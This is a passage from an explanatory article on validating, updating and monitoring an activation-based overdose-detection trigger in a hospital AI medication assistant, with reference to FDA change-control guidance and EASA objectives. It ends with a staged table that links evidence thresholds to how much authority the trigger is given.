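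FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the version before it. Suppose the plan allows sensitivity to fall by two points, and each update lowers it by one. Every update would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the third would fail a comparison with the original.

FDA's example closest to the medication assistant is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original's. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. In a variation, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan didn't include it. In another example, a ventilator company makes a change that its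 plan did include, but it also needs a new submission because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one it had named.

The guidance isn't binding, but FDA says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines.

### Adding ten examples

Suppose the silent trial turns up ten overdoses that the trigger missed, and the developers add them to the original 40. If m₄₀ is the average activation vector of the old examples and m₁₀ that of the new ones, the combined average is 0.8m₄₀ + 0.2m₁₀. The detector's direction therefore changes by

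r′ − r = 0.2(m₁₀ − m₄₀)

Adding ten examples to a trigger's training set changes the score of almost every request, including harmless ones unrelated to the new examples. Examples from a surgical ward could cause new false firings in cardiology, so the developers have to reset the threshold and test the whole trigger again.

A plan would have specified this change in advance, including where the new examples may come from, who labels them and how to refit the detector. A reasonable criterion would be that sensitivity may fall by at most two percentage points. If the new version catches all of 149 dangerous test requests that the original caught, this shows with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion. The 149 requests can't include any of the ten new examples.

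The change must also stay within the intended use. If FDA authorised the trigger for adult wards, the developers can't use the plan to extend it to newborns, however many neonatal examples they add. FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates automatically, though it says these are more complex. EASA does not currently accept learning in service.

### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold is simpler because the detector and all its scores stay the same. Decisions change only for requests that score between the old and new thresholds.

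The silent trial's log contains those scores, so the developers can see what a higher threshold would have done. For example, it might have prevented 1,500 of the 3,000 false firings and 12 of the 210 correct ones. The false positive rate would then fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, and sensitivity from 70% to 66%. A plan could permit any threshold within a stated range, as long as sensitivity stays above a stated minimum. The developers would still need new data to confirm the result.

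### Watching for drift

An approved trigger can get worse even if nobody modifies it, because patients, drugs and habits change. Two of EASA's objectives deal with this. Under SA-02, developers decide which data to record in service to notice problems and check that their design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, they define measurements, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The records should include near misses as well as accidents, in enough detail to trace a problem to its cause. EASA also suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service.

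A better version of the trigger, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would fire about 110 times a day in the hospital group, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the firings are independent. The hospital could investigate any day with more than 141 firings, which chance alone would produce less than once a year. If the false positive rate doubled, the count would rise to about 210 and staff would notice at once. But if sensitivity fell from 95% to 70%, the count would drop only from about 110 to 107.

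To watch for misses, the hospital could run a fixed set of known dangerous requests through the live system every night. This would reveal a changed model or a faulty text format, but not a new kind of overdose. To find new kinds, the hospital depends on the errors that staff record.

El Arab and colleagues describe similar problems with overall figures. In one study they reviewed, the data had changed in clinically important ways without an obvious drop in performance. Another showed that a useful model can appear to get worse because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. The medication assistant's trigger could appear to improve if doctors learn to word their questions so that it doesn't fire. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful where hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting problems and had made someone responsible.

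Adding ten examples or moving the threshold also changes what counts as normal, so 110 firings a day may no longer be the right baseline. The developers should set new target values before release and keep the previous version ready. FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for going back to a previous version.

### From laboratory test to permission to act

The table below combines these steps for the medication assistant. It is an illustration based on the rules and calculations described so far, and no regulator has set these limits. The trigger gets the authority in a row only after meeting the requirements in that row and every row above it. The limits apply to adult wards and use 95% confidence.

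| Stage | Authority allowed | Evidence required | Acceptance limit | Event that withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | None, runs on stored requests | Written definition of a dangerous request, origin of all 40 examples | Two pharmacists agree on every label | Developers see the locked test requests |
| Silent trial | Logs its decisions | Frozen version, tests on held-back requests | Catches 10 of 10 dangerous requests, fires on none of 300 harmless ones | Anyone changes the model, detector or text format |
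| Review queue | Sends questions to a pharmacist while the doctor gets the normal answer | 30-day silent trial, independent audit | False positive rate below 1% | Pharmacists can't keep up with the queue |
| Warning | Shows the answer with a warning | Dangerous requests that staff recorded during the silent trial | Misses at most 7 of 270 (sensitivity above 95%), false positive rate below 0.1% | More than 141 firings in a day, or a new miss in the nightly test |
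| Hold | Holds the answer until a pharmacist confirms it, except in emergencies | Records of how doctors respond to warnings, new silent results | Catches 299 of 299 (sensitivity above 99%), false positive rate below 0.024% | A delay harms a patient |
| Refusal | Replaces the answer with the handbook page, and the doctor can override it | Records of held answers, second audit | Catches 1,250 of 1,250 (miss rate below 0.24%), no harm from 3,000 needless holds | A refusal or miss seriously harms a patient, or the hospital adds a new type of ward |

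If the language model is replaced, the trigger loses its permission for every stage after the laboratory. It goes back to logging until the replay and a new silent trial support the old limits, while the hospital's fixed dose limits stay in force.

The trigger from the silent trial would qualify for the review queue but not for showing warnings, because it missed 81 of the 270 dangerous requests that staff recorded and the limit for showing warnings is 7 misses. It would still be useful in the queue. Pharmacists would spend less than two hours a day reading about 107 questions, seven of them dangerous.

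A much better trigger would also be unlikely to reach the last row. Once doctors see warnings, the errors that staff catch are no longer independent of the trigger, so the hospital would have to keep the trigger silent on some wards to continue measuring misses. If it were silent on half the wards, staff would record 4.5 independent cases a day, and collecting 1,250 would take about nine months. A trigger with a true sensitivity of 99.9% would have only a 29% chance of catching all 1,250.
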